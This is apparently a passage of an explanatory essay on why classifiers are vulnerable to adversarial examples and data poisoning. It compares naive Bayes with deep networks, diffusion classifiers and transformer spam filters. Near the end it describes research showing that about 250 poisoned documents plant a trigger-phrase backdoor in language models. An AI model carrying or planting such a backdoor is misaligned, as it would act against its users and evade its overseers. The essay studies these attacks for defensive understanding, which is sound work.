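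Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes within that slice and still tilt so that it passes very close to the images. For linear classifiers, they measured the tilt as the angle between the weights and the line joining the averages of the two classes. Gaussian naive Bayes has no tilt if all features have the same standard deviation, because its weights then point along that line, but it can tilt a lot if the standard deviations differ. In the earlier example with a noisy feature A and a precise feature B, the angle is 76 degrees for naive Bayes and about 10 degrees for the best robust classifier.

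*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that adversarial examples also exist inside the slice. If tilting applies only to changes that take an image out of the slice, it can't be the whole explanation.

### Fragile patterns that are real

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. A feature in their paper can be any function of the image, including one a network has learned. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the class, and non-robust if an attacker's small changes can remove or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, robust or not.

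They tested whether non-robust features are real patterns:

1. Take a training photograph from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the photograph as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these photographs and test it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

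When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the second network was 63.3% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they always replaced each class with the same other class, so that the visible content was matched with the wrong label, it was 43.7% accurate. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The second network could only have learned to classify ordinary photographs from the small changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in new photographs.

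This result is evidence against extending Kuleshov and colleagues' explanation, spurious tokens, to photographs, because a pattern that arose by chance in the training set would not help with new images. The result fits Tsipras and colleagues' weak features much better. It also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same kind of data can find the same fragile patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs, the designs that learned most from them were also the ones most often fooled by the original network's adversarial examples.

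The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some that a network can't learn anything useful from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that their test of usefulness is too narrow and proposes checking whether a feature also helps under other methods of training.

### Features that share units

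The designer of a naive Bayes filter chooses its features, and each feature has a separate weight. A deep network learns its features during training and can represent more of them than a layer has units, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this overlap. Suppose an attacker activates each of $m$ features by a small amount $\delta_i$, and feature $i$ overlaps with a target feature by $c_i$. The target's activation changes by

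$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i c_i$$

This is the same kind of sum as in the linear argument, but inside the network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the connection explicit. Linearity makes it possible to attack by following the gradient, and the arrangement of the learned features determines which directions are sensitive.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature occurred less often, the networks stored more features and became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both the overlap between features and the vulnerability. This result could not have been predicted from naive Bayes, which has no shared units in which features could interfere with one another.

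The evidence from ResNet18, a full-sized image network, is less direct. Adversarially trained versions were easier to break down into separate features, which suggests that their features overlap less. But nobody knows how to change the overlap in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis couldn't test whether reducing it makes the network more robust.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two explanations by training the same kind of small network on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which he labeled non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features in every setting, even where ordinary training kept them all. However, the experiment's design largely guaranteed this result. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so they counted 900 times as much in the squared error the network minimized.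 The attack was also several times larger than the largest value a weak feature could take.

Researchers still do not agree on what causes adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes another cause, which is that the set of images a network assigns to a class has far too many dimensions.

### Effects that depend on one another

If the effects of separate changes simply add up, an attacker gains nothing by making them in stages. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared the fast gradient sign method with an attack that takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Their target was a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits:

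| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |

For the smallest changes, the attacks are almost equally effective, as they would be against a linear score. At 0.15, the attack with 20 steps leaves only about half as many correct answers. The network has ten classes, which could account for part of the difference. The best direction for one pixel evidently depends on the changes already made to the others. The linear explanation therefore describes small changes to this network well but becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

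Interactions can also help a defender. A network can keep its scores nearly constant around every training example and still separate the classes, which a linear score cannot do. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network partly on altered digits, its error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to about 0.8%. The table suggests that an attack with more steps would have caused more errors.

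### Does modelling dependence make a classifier safer?

Modelling the dependence between features should help when naive Bayes counts one clue several times, as with the fake reply that changed three features at once. But a model that describes the dependence between pixels can have other weaknesses.

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, meaning that it models how common each input is in each class and then applies Bayes' rule. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, kept Bayes' rule but replaced the independence assumption. Their "deep Bayes" classifiers add hidden variables $z$. In one version,

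$$P(x \mid y) = \int P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)\,dz$$

The pixels are independent once both the class and $z$ are known. Averaging over $z$ makes them dependent, just as rain and thunder are dependent for someone who doesn't know whether there was lightning.

Li and colleagues tested four such classifiers against attackers who knew everything about them. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, repeated gradient steps reduced their accuracy to between 2.3% and 29.7%. The best classifier's lead depended partly on the choice of attack. In a larger test, it was 31% accurate against the same attack but 5% accurate against a variant that carries momentum from one step to the next. On photographs of airplanes and frogs, with changes of up to 0.05, the four classifiers were 67.3% to 83.9% accurate on images that every model had classified correctly before the attack.

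The generative classifiers were generally more robust than comparable classifiers that model only the probability of the class given the input. But two of the generative models were less than 50% accurate on all ten CIFAR-10 classes even without an attack, which is one reason the researchers tested on only two classes. They didn't claim that the models would resist every attack, and they mentioned naive Bayes spam filters as an example of generative classifiers that are fragile.

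Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, describe photographs far better than naive Bayes does. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns one into a classifier. The classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error. A small error indicates that the image is probable in that class, so the method applies Bayes' rule, as naive Bayes does, but without assuming that pixels are independent.

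They also added a repair step, which first changes the image by up to 8/255 per pixel to make it more probable under the diffusion model. The attacker on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel by the same amount:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SBGC (generative) | 95.0% | 0% |
| HybViT (generative) | 95.9% | 0% |
| JEM (generative) | 92.9% | 8.2% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% |
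| Repair step, then an ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% |
| Repair step, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% |

The first three rows show that a generative classifier can fail completely. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already used small changes to raise the error rate of a generative model of handwritten digits from 0.88% to 97.5%. The diffusion classifier does much better, but it remains well below the adversarially trained network until the repair step is added. An ordinary network with the same repair step does almost as well. The diffusion model's representation of how pixels depend on one another therefore seems to help mainly by undoing the attack before classification.

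Chen and colleagues also calculated that an optimal diffusion classifier would be 100% accurate under attack. This is weak evidence about accuracy on new images, because they defined the optimal model as one that fits the test images as well as the training images. Such a model only has to match an altered image to a nearby image that it was already fitted to.

Even the 75.7% may be too high, because it was measured with an approximate attack. An exact attack on the repair process takes so much memory that Chen and colleagues could run it only on a version with one repair step instead of five. That version was 69.5% accurate under the exact attack and 69.9% under the approximate one, which is reassuring, but the gap could be larger with five steps. Such estimates can be much too high. DiffPure, an earlier defence, uses a diffusion model to clean images, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness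 in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its accuracy under attack dropped from 70.64% in the original test to 45.83% in a later one.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.5% accuracy under attack for a diffusion classifier without a repair step, more than twice Chen and colleagues' figure. It used a different diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

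More recent work uses diffusion models to support adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found that the features inside a diffusion model are more robust to small attacks than those of an ordinary network, but still need adversarial training to be competitive. Chen and colleagues' repair step uses both randomness and optimization when an input arrives. Huang, Chen and Lin note that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that rely on either, because stronger attacks have often broken them.

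None of these tests changes only how the classifier treats dependence between features. The closest comparison may be *Generative Robust Classification* (2022), which trained a generative classifier and an ordinary one of similar capacity against attacks. The two classifiers were about as accurate as each other, both with and without an attack, but the generative one was much more robust to large changes in the input.

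### A prediction about rare words

Poisoning allows a more specific comparison, because counting shows exactly how a naive Bayes weight depends on the size of the data set. None of the papers cited makes the following calculation, which uses only the smoothing formula. Suppose each class has $N$ clean training examples, and a certain word occurs in none of them. An attacker adds $k$ examples with that word to class 1. With add-one smoothing, the word's weight becomes

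$$\ln\frac{k+1}{N+k+2} - \ln\frac{1}{N+2} = \ln(k+1) - \ln\left(1 + \frac{k}{N+2}\right)$$

The last term is close to zero when $N$ is much larger than $k$, so the weight is about $\ln(k+1)$ whatever the size of the data set.

A common word is different. Suppose it occurs in a share $p$ of each class, and the attacker wants to raise its share in class 1 to $q$. Ignoring smoothing, this takes

$$k = N\,\frac{q - p}{1 - q}$$

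poisoned examples, which is a fixed fraction of the data. Doubling the share of a word from 10% to 20% gives it a weight of only 0.69 and takes one poisoned example for every eight clean ones in the class.

| Clean examples per class | Weight of an unseen word after 250 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed to double a common word's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 1,250 |
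| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 125,000 |

The unseen word doesn't appear in the clean data, so adding more clean data can't offset the poisoned examples. Changing a classification with this word takes about 250 poisoned examples when the gap is 5.5 and about 22,000 when the gap is 10.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studies poisoned examples that contain a trigger, a signal that an attacker can later add to an input to change how it is classified. It shows that a linear classifier fitted by least squares detects the trigger only through a shift in the average of the poisoned examples. The trigger's effect on this classifier is proportional to the poisoned share of the data. Unlike this classifier, a deep network can learn a new feature for the trigger.

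### What happened in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a pattern that looks like the one for rare words. They studied backdoors, which make a language model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Only 250 poisoned documents were needed to create a backdoor in every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

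In the main experiment, larger models also had more clean text, so they might have needed fewer poisoned documents if not for the extra clean text. But when Souly and colleagues further trained an existing model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share.

The resemblance to naive Bayes is not evidence that the two work the same way, because any learner could show this pattern if clean data contained almost nothing about the trigger. Even the failure at 100 documents doesn't distinguish them, since naive Bayes could fail there too. Its weight rises smoothly from 4.6 at 100 examples to 5.5 at 250, so with a gap of 5, 100 examples would be too few to change the classification but 250 would be enough.

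Naive Bayes ignores the order of its training examples, and adding more clean examples to both classes leaves the weight of the unseen word at about $\ln(k+1)$. A language model, by contrast, learns by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments in which later ones can undo earlier ones. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, and that the number of poisoned examples needed to create one depended somewhat on how they were spread over the training. They suggest that the model may need a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned text, but leave this to further research.

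The trigger also works differently in language models. In naive Bayes, each word of a phrase adds its own weight, so part of the phrase has part of the effect. The poisoned language models, however, mostly behaved normally when given a similar phrase. A better test of the comparison would use triggers already common in clean text, for which naive Bayes predicts that the number of poisoned documents must grow in proportion to the data.

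Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give language models before release. They also studied only a few simple kinds of misbehaviour.

### Spam filters built on transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also filter spam, and they can interpret a word from its context. Hummel and colleagues trained a small one, DistilBERT, on a public collection of 5,574 text messages. It classified 98.75% of the test messages correctly and caught 93% of the spam. They then edited a few spam messages by replacing some letters with digits, inserting spaces, and adding a polite ending such as "Thanks for your time." Most of these edits changed the filter's spam probability only modestly, and it still caught every example they show. The same ending would lower the score of the four-word naive Bayes filter by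 2.20.

This is weak evidence that transformers are safer, because the researchers chose the edits in advance instead of searching for ones that would fool the filter. Searching made a large difference in Lowd and Meek's tests of good words. Hummel and colleagues describe their own test as a limited check of robustness, and they cite earlier work in which carefully designed edits fooled classifiers based on BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives.
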